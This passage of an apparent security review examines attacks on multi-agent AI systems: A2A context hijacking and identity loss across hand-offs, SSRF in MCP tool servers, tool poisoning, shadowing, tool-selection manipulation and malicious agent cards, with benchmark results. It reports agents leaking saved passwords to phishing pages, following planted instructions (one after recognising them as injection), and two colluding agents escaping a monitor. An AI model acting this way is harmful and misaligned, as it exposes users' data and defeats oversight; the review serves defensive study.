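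| Pausing for input or a login | Authorisation that grows beyond its original scope; loss of identity across hand-offs; circular delegation; no time limit on pauses |

Not all of them help an attacker reach another system. Circular delegation and unlimited pauses, for example, can only block work.

Five runs of the search produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three authors reviewed the other 16. They accepted 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, a reported precision of 73.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification without a state machine, produced nine candidates in two runs, and none passed the same check.

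The precision figure of 73.3% rests on Lotfi and colleagues' own judgement, and it doesn't measure how many weaknesses the search missed. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. Together, the two figures imply that the search missed nothing, which nobody can know for a specification with no complete list of its faults. A2A may well have further weaknesses. When Lotfi and colleagues ran the first two steps on 14 protocols with known state machines, the framework recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions.

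#### Conversation contexts have no owner

An A2A context identifier groups the tasks of one conversation. Microsoft (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the called agent creates the identifier at the first exchange and the caller returns it with each later message. The specification ties each task to the caller that created it but has no such rule for the context.

Suppose the HR agent has been discussing a salary dispute with the knowledge agent. The ticket agent, which has its own valid login, sends the knowledge agent a new task with that conversation's identifier. A compliant knowledge agent may accept the task and include the salary discussion in its model's input when it answers. The ticket agent can then obtain payroll information without contacting the HR agent or opening the payroll database. Its message also stays in the conversation history, where it can affect later answers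 to the HR agent.

The attacker must know a valid identifier. In MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker, an agent that passes requests on to others, creates new identifiers for the requests it receives. An identifier leaked from one hop would then give access only to that conversation, not to the whole chain. Still, at least one widely available implementation seems to have accepted context identifiers without checking who owned them. An outside contributor, amit-raut, reported this gap in version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python development kit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*.

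Lotfi and colleagues propose that the called agent link each context to the login that created it and deny access to anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

#### Identity disappears across hand-offs

Since A2A verifies only the immediate caller, requests for further logins are a particular problem, because they travel back along the whole chain.

An engineer might ask the ticket agent whether a fault affects the current release. The ticket agent asks the knowledge agent, which an attacker controls, and the knowledge agent asks the deployment agent. The deployment agent needs a login to the code repository, so it pauses the task and asks for authorisation. When the request reaches the engineer, it appears to come from the ticket agent and doesn't show which agent needs the login or why. If the engineer supplies a credential and the agents forward it, the knowledge agent can keep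 a copy and reuse it.

Here the attacker does end up with a stolen credential, which the engineer handed over during what looked like a normal task. The service that issues the credential can't easily prevent this, because the chain isn't visible to it either.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that each request carry a signed record of the original requester and every hand-off. They also propose restricting credentials to one recipient and tying them to its key, so an agent in the middle could not reuse them. A draft posted at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, similarly proposes short-lived signed tokens that preserve the requester's identity along a chain of A2A calls.

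Eon has built a workaround that writes the user's identity into the context identifier, where the receiving agent reads it. Schifter warns that this works because Eon owns both the sending and receiving agents. A2A has no rule on who owns a context, so another company that copied the idea would need to check the identity in the identifier against the caller's login.

#### Nobody attests an agent's skills

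A2A agents describe their own skills on agent cards. A signature on a card confirms who published it, but not whether the agent has those skills. A malicious agent might advertise payroll tax calculations, receive a task with salary data, copy the data and return invented figures. This would not violate the protocol, and the next agent in the chain might use those figures.

In this case the HR agent delivers the data, so the attacker doesn't have to reach payroll. The proposed fix would require the client to check an attestation from a third party it already trusts before delegating a sensitive task. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation can't guarantee how the agent will behave once it has the data.

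The researchers also built machine-checked models of these three weaknesses. In the models, each attack was possible with A2A's existing protections and impossible once they added the proposed fix. They reported the context and identity problems, which they consider the most severe, to the project's maintainers. The A2A Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

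A2ASecBench, a security benchmark for A2A systems, adds to this analysis by attacking running software. It covers six attacks, some on the supply of agents and others on the protocol's logic, and includes ordinary tasks to measure whether a defence also makes the system less useful. In tests on the A2A project's own demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance, the attacks often got past the default safeguards. These systems are a fairly easy target because their purpose is to show how the protocol works.

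### A tool server's place in the network extends reach

So far, S(a) has contained only the systems an agent is meant to use, but the agent's tools may be able to connect to others. Suppose the knowledge agent has a tool that fetches web pages linked from the wiki, and the tool's MCP server runs inside the company network. If the server will fetch any address it receives, injected text can lead the agent to request an internal page, and the server will return the contents to the model's input. The knowledge agent could then read an administration page on the production cluster without involving the deployment agent.

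This flaw, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), is much older than AI agents, but agents give an outsider a new way to choose the address. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) lists the likely targets as internal services closed to the internet, services that answer only requests from their own machine, and a cloud provider's metadata service, which can return login credentials. To calculate reach properly, a company has to add to S(a) everything that an agent's tool servers can connect to and use.

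A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and other data sources, meant that a request to an apparently safe address could be redirected to an internal system. Google describes the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, in its entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). Toolbox ran some checks on the values that callers supplied, but it followed redirects without restriction and did not check the final network address. An attacker, or text in data that an agent had read, could supply a path that triggered such a redirect.

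The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google published the entry on 31 July 2026, with no reports of exploitation, and scored the severity at 8.0 out of 10. That score includes a high impact on Toolbox itself but none on other systems, even though the description mentions requests to internal endpoints, so a company worried about lateral movement might rate the flaw higher. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the US government's page on the flaw, lists Google's score but no independent one.

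Google disclosed a related problem in the same product a few days earlier. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), a tool that retrieves pages of healthcare records attached its access token to every request, whatever the destination. An attacker who supplied an outside address could receive the token and, depending on the configuration, use it on other Google Cloud services. Google gave this flaw a severity score of 8.4, which did count the impact on other systems.

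Some attacks on tool servers bypass the model. Schneider describes CVE-2026-27826, a flaw in a server that connects agents to the workplace products Jira and Confluence. An attacker could obtain cloud credentials without logging in by making the server request them. The flaw was in the code that handles web requests, so a review of the server's tool descriptions would not have found it.

A2A software has the same weakness when it contacts the address on an agent card without checking it. The contributor who reported the context problem in the Python kit also reported that the kit did this. Eon, which lets customers add their own agents, checks both the agent's address and the address of its login service.

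The Toolbox flaw attracted wider attention in October 2026 as one of a group. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five. JPMorgan's documentation server had one tool that fetched content only from approved domains and another that fetched it from any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw.

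In May the researcher had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake. The five cases fit the prediction, but without knowing how many servers the researcher examined and found sound, we can't tell how common the flaw is. The researcher also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

#### How much of "protocol pivoting" do the disclosures establish?

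The disclosures appeared under the name protocol pivoting, a term from the May preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026). It means entering through one protocol and exploiting trust between protocols to gain abilities available only through another. In the preprint's three scenarios, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A by exploiting one agent's trust in another, moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating a legitimate agent, or injects text that crosses from one protocol to the other and changes what happens there.

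In a version Syed describes, an agent reads injected text, calls a tool against an internal service, and delegates a task to a second agent, which then negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity. The five fixed flaws support only the step in which a tool server contacts a system it should not. They don't show an attacker moving from that system to a second agent or an outside company. In the draft, Syed leaves movement across protocols for further analysis, and had tested the accompanying scanner only on purpose-built test servers.

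In the press, Antipov (2026) went further, reporting the disclosures under the headline *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (agents have "learned to infect one another with commands" through MCP trust relationships). The Toolbox flaw, which Antipov says Google fixed in version 1.5.0, involved a server following a redirect and no second agent. The other flaw in the article, in a data export server from the security company Rapid7, had a severity score of only 2.7 and let an attacker insert data into a database query.

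In the example company, a complete pivot would start with the stranger's email and pass through the ticket agent to the knowledge agent. The knowledge agent would then use its page-fetching tool to retrieve something from an internal server, and use what it retrieved to get the deployment agent to change production. Separate experiments and disclosures provide evidence for each kind of step, but neither the October disclosures nor A2ABreak demonstrates the whole sequence in a working company system.

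## Is a system of several agents easier to compromise than a single agent?

The attacks described so far ran through several agents, but that doesn't prove that using several agents made them possible. The stranger's email might have fooled a single agent just as easily. If so, the example company should work on permissions and stored passwords. If the links between agents add danger, it also has to decide which agents may talk to one another.

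Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents only amplify existing risks, through the access they inherit. On this view, an agent that can open the payroll database is dangerous for the same reason as an employee account with too many rights, and the remedy is the same. The request-forgery flaws in tool servers fit this view well.

Yang and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can fail together in ways that checking each agent separately may miss. Both views can be right because they can apply to different failures.

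### Four roles that interaction can play

In their review, led from Johns Hopkins University, Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure by what interaction between agents contributes.

A failure that a multi-agent system inherits stays much the same when a single agent does the whole job. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the user's saved password to a fake Amazon login page in every run, whether one agent did the task or seven shared it.

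An amplified failure can also happen to a single agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more lasting or more harmful. GPT-5.4 gave the password to the same login page in 11% of single-agent runs and 69% of team runs. The label depends on the model and set-up as well as the attack, since one page produced an inherited failure in one model and an amplified failure in another.

A composition-induced failure appears only when a system combines several agents or steps. *From Monoliths to Swarms* describes an attack called Telephone Loop, in which one website gets a shopping agent to reveal its role in the team. Another site then instructs the research agent to hand a task back to that role. Because the shopping agent is still waiting for the research agent, the requests form a loop and the run crashes. With the standard instructions, the attack worked in an average of 80% of runs for three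 models and never for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single agent can't fail this way because it has no other agent to wait for. However, the attack only stops work and doesn't give the attacker access to another system.

Structurally multi-agent failures, such as collusion or a rigged vote, can happen only between agents. *ORBIT* (2026) reports coding tests in which a monitoring model cut one compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12% but left the rate for two colluding agents unchanged at 30%. Testing with only one compromised agent would have overstated the monitor's effectiveness.

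### Most evaluations lack the comparison

Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 tested inherited or amplified failures, which could also happen to a single agent, but only six of the 21 ran a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked on a multi-agent system, but not whether having several agents made the attack easier.

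Failures with no single-agent counterpart need a different control. The researcher has to keep the agents and change the relation between them, for instance by removing a link. Only 12 of the 36 evaluations that cover such failures did something of this kind. (Some evaluations count in both groups.)

In 42 of the 44, the set of agents was fixed before the test began. The other two let agents create more agents, but under a single administrator. The audit therefore found almost no evidence about systems that agents from other organisations can join, and supporting such systems is a main purpose of A2A.

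Thirteen of the evaluations calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same event. One may count messages, another agents and another whole runs. Of the figures given earlier, the 69% for GPT-5.4 is the share of runs in which a password reached the attacker, while AgentWorm's 63% counts only trials in which the second agent also passed the attack on. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the phishing page is the stronger attack.

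### What the matched comparisons found

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) is one of the six comparisons. It tests GPT-4o as a single agent and in five multi-agent designs on four existing benchmarks. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed in full.

| Design | Harmful code (RedCode) | Instructions injected into the prompt (ASB) | Harmful web tasks (SafeArena) | Harmful tool use (AgentHarm) |
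|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 63% | 82% | 46% | 57% |
| Magentic-One, with orchestrator | 84% | 93% | 34% | 29% |
| LangGraph, with orchestrator | 53% | 76% | 17% | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents, with orchestrator | 70% | 71% | not reported | 21% |
| Swarm, no orchestrator | 73% | 99% | 16% | 66% |
| LangGraph, no orchestrator | 25% | 84% | 18% | 28% |

In 12 of the 19 multi-agent results, the team completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. One of the 12 is doubtful, because the outcome shares for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%. A team can also complete few harmful tasks because it tries and fails. LangGraph without an orchestrator completed only 25% of the RedCode tasks, but in another 41% it took harmful actions without finishing the task.

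Arora and colleagues attribute Magentic-One's results on web tasks partly to the small commands it gives sub-agents, such as clicking a button, which hide the task's purpose. This may explain why Magentic-One did worse than LangGraph, but it did no worse than the single agent on those tasks, so there is no disadvantage to explain in that comparison.

The other comparison, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), concerns privacy. It tested five older models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each model ran each scenario once as a single agent and once as a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. The final answer revealed a field it shouldn't have in 43% of single-agent runs and 27% of two-agent runs.

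The two agents protected sensitive data much less well in their messages to each other, which contained unnecessary sensitive data in 69% of runs. In 42% of runs, the final answer contained no such data but the messages or shared memory did. Counting every channel, exposure rose from 43% to 69%, but this compares three channels with one, and sending a diagnosis to a colleague inside the system is less serious than sending it to a stranger. The rate for messages was about the same with and without an attacker, so the result describes ordinary oversharing, though an intruder who later got into the worker agent would benefit from it.

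*From Monoliths to Swarms*, which is not among the 44 audited works, tested newer models. It kept the model, tools, browser and task the same and changed only the number of agents. Besides the phishing page, it tested a forum post that recommended uploading the user's session tokens to fix a checkout error. Each figure below comes from 36 runs.

| Model | Phishing page: one agent | Phishing page: team | Forum post: one agent | Forum post: team |
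|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

The phishing result is the closest of these to lateral movement. Only the team's credential manager could read the saved passwords, but when the shopping agent asked it to log in, it often acted as a confused deputy and submitted the password without checking the site.

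With GPT-5.2, the team seems harder to compromise through the forum post than the single agent. However, most of the attack's failures against the GPT teams occurred because agents mistakenly reported that tools were missing, so the team was probably confused rather than cautious. Adding security warnings to the agents' instructions reduced the forum attack's success rate to zero for three of the four single agents but only one of the four teams. The warned single agents often avoided the hostile post, while the teams kept opening it.

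### A weaker colleague or the hand-off itself?

Companies often give sub-agents a cheaper model, so moving from one agent to several may change both the number of agents and the model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tests the effects of these two changes separately. The systems answered 180 questions using a store of files that included forged records, and the test counted wrong answers that matched the forgery.

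| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the weaker reader accounts for nearly all of the increase. When Claude Code's orchestrator read the five forged documents itself, it noticed every time that origin details were missing. The weaker sub-agent's report mentioned this in only 96 of 180 runs. The orchestrator contributed too, since it accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 runs despite what the report said.

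Some forgeries succeeded so often without delegation that delegating could raise their success rate only slightly. A false correction notice fooled Codex's orchestrator in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and in all 180 when it delegated. The test used questions about fictional events, so it shows how agents come to accept a false claim, not how an attacker gains access to a system.

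### Who can talk to whom

NetSafe, a 2025 study cited by Yang and colleagues, placed hostile agents in networks with different topologies (arrangements of links between agents) and found that topology affects how far an attack spreads. MESA, from 2026, removes or masks individual links to find the ones that matter most for security. In the example company, this method would probably identify the link between the ticket agent and the knowledge agent, because removing it shrinks the ticket agent's reach the most.

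*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compares a single agent with three multi-agent topologies. In a star, all communication goes through an orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, agents talk directly to one another. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that GPT-4o systems completed.

| Topology | Browser tasks | Code tasks | Desktop tasks |
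|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Star | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh | 7% | 21% | 14% |

The star was the worst choice for browser tasks but the best of the three team designs for code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents in a mesh can see the whole request and refuse it, while specialists in a star see only isolated steps. In the code chain, a harmful request may look like an approved specification by the time it reaches the agent that writes the program. The desktop figures are weak evidence because the difference between 5% and 9% is only two of 44 tasks.

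In these tests the user was malicious, whereas the example company's risk comes from text written by a stranger. A model that refuses harmful requests from users may still be deceived by a harmful web page. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles, but a GPT-5.4 team gave its password to the phishing page in 69% of runs.

### When separating roles helps

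Dividing the work can also make a system safer. When Hagag and colleagues put an orchestrator in front of one executor, the completion rate for harmful browser tasks fell from 10% to 5%, and refusals at the planning stage rose from 75% to at least 90%. But splitting the browser tools between two specialists raised the completion rate for harmful tasks to 38%, even though the system became slightly better at ordinary tasks. For harmful code tasks, adding an orchestrator raised the completion rate from 9% to 14% even with a single executor. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that role separation, tested as a privacy defence, reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 22% but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 28%.

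Separating access rights has a more basic advantage, which most of these experiments don't measure. If the example company replaced its four agents with one that held the rights to all seven systems, a stranger's email would go directly to an agent with access to payroll. With four agents, the attacker's instruction has to survive two hand-offs first. But four linked agents are clearly worse than the ticket agent alone, with access only to its mailbox and ticket store. Whether several agents are easier to compromise than one therefore depends on what the single agent is allowed to do.

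### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would therefore give the single agent and the team the same total rights, and report results for a single agent with narrowly limited rights separately. It would use the same model in every role, because otherwise the result may mostly reflect the weakest model that reads the attacker's text. The task, the security instructions, the attacker's access and the number of attempts would also stay the same. The test also needs to define a successful attack the same way for both systems and check the same channels in each, or the team will look worse just because it has more channels to check.

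The researchers would also record whether the agents saw the hostile text and could do their ordinary work, so as not to mistake a confused agent for a resistant one. They would repeat each case. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, two runs on the same question disagreed 13% of the time, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

No published comparison meets all these conditions. The existing ones do show that combining agents can create new weaknesses, because Telephone Loop needs at least two agents and GPT-5.4 resisted the phishing page far better alone than in a team. But teams are not always less safe, since many of Arora and colleagues' teams completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. A company can't use a percentage from any of these studies to estimate its own risk. It would have to test its own agents, with the models, links and rights they actually have.

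## How can a registry entry steer an agent before any tool runs?

In most of the attacks described so far, hostile text reached an agent through an email, a web page or another agent's message. It can also arrive in a tool's description. Suppose an administrator at the example company adds a currency converter to the internal registry, and all four agents load it. If the converter's description contains an instruction for the model (tool poisoning), all four models read it, even if no agent ever calls the tool.

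This attacker can reach up to seven systems without needing one agent to influence another. The converter's description is already in the HR agent's input, whereas a stranger's email has to survive two hand-offs to get from the ticket agent to payroll.

### What the model reads and what the user sees

Models have to take some direction from tool descriptions, because the descriptions explain what each tool does and when to use it. A legitimate description may well contain an instruction, such as to use a different tool for large files. A model therefore can't ignore every instruction in a description, and MCP provides no label that separates legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

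Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that users typically don't see complete tool descriptions while an agent is working. Some clients, such as Cline and Claude CLI, show them on a configuration page during set-up. When Claude Desktop or Cline asks for approval of a tool call, the window contains every parameter, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long value. In the researchers' demonstration, stolen credentials were in the part hidden from view. People who approve many calls a day also tend to stop reading them.

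### Tool poisoning on real servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of tool poisoning, used 45 live MCP servers with 353 tools between them. In each test case, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the agent an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

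The researchers tested 16 models, running four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the paper reports results for 20 "agents". The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3%.

Models rarely refused the planted instructions. Wang and colleagues counted a refusal only when the model explicitly identified the instruction as malicious or suspicious and declined to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in less than 3% of its valid responses. Attacks could also fail without a refusal. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked, which protects the user but doesn't alert anyone to the attack.

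In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, but a company would still consider it unsafe. The 36.5% average therefore understates how often the descriptions influenced the models.

Attacks written for tool results did badly when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants them in tool results, succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. A tool result is the most recent text in the model's context, whereas a description is one of many that have been there since the start. A model's score on ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to how it handles tool poisoning.

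### The poisoned tool may never run

The currency converter's description can lead the knowledge agent to call the document store's own tools, even if the agent never calls the converter. This is implicit tool poisoning. An administrator who suspects the converter may find no calls to it in the logs, and a monitor that watches only what suspicious tools do will miss the attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, built a system that writes such descriptions automatically. It revises each one using feedback from two models, one that judges whether the attack worked and one that judges whether the text looks malicious. They tested the revised descriptions in 12 model settings on the 548 MCPTox cases of this type. In eight settings, the attack success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than with the original handwritten descriptions.

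The highest rate was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, up from 48.2%. That baseline is odd because Wang and colleagues had measured only 1 to 7% for the same model and type of attack. The increases for o1-mini, from 60% to 83%, and DeepSeek-V3, from 45% to 78%, are more trustworthy because their baselines roughly match those in the earlier paper.

Detection rates varied widely between scanning methods. One method flagged as few as 0.3% of the optimised descriptions, while a second flagged 22% with one model and 31% with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models catch more of these descriptions.

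### How do newer models do?

All the models in those two papers are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026, including several released that year. They ran each model through 11 agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. All 45 of their attack scenarios targeted a fake secret in a shared folder.

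Wang and colleagues recorded which tool calls a model generated. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools, with a test server standing in for the attacker's machine. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
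| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the test server in 12% of the successful attacks, or about 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. The 2.8% is a minimum, because in most of the other successful attacks the agent made the attacker's call, but the malicious tool was a dummy that only recorded the request and could not send the secret on.

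DeepSeek-R1 looks very safe here, but it was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 71%. The scenarios differed, but the model may also be poor at completing tool calls in these frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did their ordinary tasks without poisoning, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks or was just unable to complete the calls. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted is better, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, however, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

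Both earlier papers suggested that more capable models are easier to poison because they follow instructions better. In MCPTox, for example, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 14% to 42%. The July results don't fit such a simple rule. Anthropic's newest models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think each developer's safety training explains most of the difference, which is plausible, but they couldn't measure it.

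The low rates at the top of the table also come from fixed attacks based on published techniques, and the models' training data may have included similar ones. An attacker who keeps rewriting a description until it works, as Li and colleagues' system did, might succeed more than 0.4% of the time. The test doesn't cover models released after July 2026.

### Shadowing: one server changes how another's tool works

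Suppose the HR agent has a tool for sending payslips from the company's own payroll server. An employee asks for a payslip, so the agent should call that tool. But the currency converter's description contains a rule about where to send payslips, and the agent follows it and fills in the attacker's address. The payroll server works correctly, and its log shows a normal request from the right agent.

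This is shadowing, in which one server's description changes how an agent uses another server's tool. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) recounts that Invariant Labs, the security company that disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025, treated shadowing as a form of that attack. It is also another case of the confused deputy, because the converter's owner has no rights to payroll and uses the HR agent's rights instead.

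MCPTox contains many cases like this one, in which a poisoned description alters the parameters of a legitimate call. These attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for the implicit attacks that triggered an unrelated call. Wang and colleagues suggest that altered parameters are harder for a model to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted and only one value is wrong. Shaikh and Montaruli's shadowing scenario succeeded in only 13.9% of runs, but a single scenario is weak evidence about a whole type of attack.

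A malicious server can also give its tool the same name as a legitimate one. What happens then depends on the software that combines the servers' tool lists. In the July test, Pydantic AI refused to register the duplicate, which stopped 250 runs before the model had read anything. For five other frameworks, the researchers' own test code kept the malicious version, because the frameworks' connectors would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two tools. The test therefore can't show which tool those five would keep in normal use.

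### Does the software around the model help?

Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checks tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. Pydantic AI's rate was 17%, mostly because of a rule about duplicate names that wasn't designed to stop poisoning. AG2 had the lowest rate, 5%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, which wasn't a deliberate defence either.

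The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. The response for the MCP development kit was that the host application should review tool calls. Each position is defensible alone, but together they leave the checking to whoever assembles the agent, who may well assume that the framework does it.

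Finished applications can do more than a library can, since they also control what the user sees. Huang and colleagues tried four types of tool poisoning on their seven clients, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them except Gemini CLI. The same model gave different results in different clients. The researchers trace the weaknesses to two things:

- **Checks before the model reads the metadata.** Five of the seven clients had no static validation, meaning that they passed on a server's descriptions without inspecting the text. The MCP specification doesn't require such a check.
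- **Visible parameters.** A user can stop a bad call only if the approval window shows what the agent is about to send, and to whom.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't establish that because they barely varied the model. When Shaikh and Montaruli varied both the model and the framework, the model made by far the larger difference overall. The framework could still matter a lot for a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across nine frameworks whose average rates were similar. Frameworks also don't have approval windows, so the July test is weak evidence of how much a well-designed application could add. A company therefore has reason to consider both the client and the model.

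### Selection manipulation: winning the choice between similar tools

Suppose the registry lists two tools for searching the wiki, one from the company and one from an attacker. The attacker's description only has to make the model choose the attacker's tool, and it can do this without a hidden command. That tool then receives every search and can copy the queries or return false results.

With a large catalogue, an agent often chooses in two steps. A retrieval program scores each description by its similarity to the request and keeps the best few, and the model then picks one of those. The attacker has to win both times:

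P(chosen) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen, if retrieved)

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that uses one part of a malicious tool's description to get the tool retrieved and another to get the model to choose it. The first part resembles the requests that users are likely to make. The attacker couldn't see the catalogue, the retrieval program, the model or the users' requests, and had to practise on substitutes. On MetaTool, a tool-choice benchmark, the malicious tool was retrieved every time, and the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time when GPT-4o made the choice.

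ToolHijacker still works on newer models. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) ran it on GPT-5 with ten tools available at a time, and it succeeded in 81% of cases on one benchmark and 89% on another. Their own attack succeeded in 92% and 90% of cases, and in 80% when a different model had 20 tools to choose from.

These figures look more dramatic than they are, because a model choosing at random between two tools that do the same job would pick the attacker's about half the time. One older method, which rewrites a description in the style of an advertisement, scored 36% and 51% on GPT-5, so it may have had no effect. A rate of 80 or 90% is well above chance, but the researchers measured only which tool the model chose and didn't build any harmful tools.

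Human review may not help much here. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description averaged 4.03 and their own attack description averaged 4.00. ToolHijacker's description, which bluntly demanded that the tool be preferred, averaged 2.68. Showing users the full description, as Huang and colleagues recommend, should therefore expose crude poisoning more often than skilfully worded poisoning.

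### Agent cards have the same weakness

An A2A agent card can mislead an orchestrator's model in the same way, before the other agent does anything. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses an attacker controlled.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the possible manipulations of a card into ten kinds.

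| Group | Kind | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Adds direct commands for the orchestrator's model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Makes inflated claims or comparisons to get chosen |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Targets an automated checker and asks for a clean verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from what the agent does |
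| | Skill chaining | Lists harmless skills that are dangerous in combination |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters or other encodings |
| | Context pollution | Buries an instruction in a mass of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Gives an address that leads somewhere unexpected |
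| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory to hinder checks |

Eight of the ten apply directly to MCP, according to the researchers. The other two, URL pivot and metadata gaps, need some adaptation.

Two annotators independently read all 310 cards from the researchers' internet scan. They agreed on 300 and disagreed only about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

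About 9% of the public cards contained something questionable, and outright attacks were very rare. The annotators judged only the text, so a card with modest, sensible claims could still belong to an agent that steals whatever it receives, and some of the suspicious cards may just be overeager marketing. One card, for a crypto-analysis agent, included a request to make the agent the top recommendation in the middle of ordinary promotional copy. A person would probably skip over that as advertising, but an orchestrator's model might act on it.

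### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A2A lets a publisher sign an agent card but doesn't require it. The publisher computes the signature from the card's text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. If the orchestrator can match the key to its owner, it can also identify who published the card.

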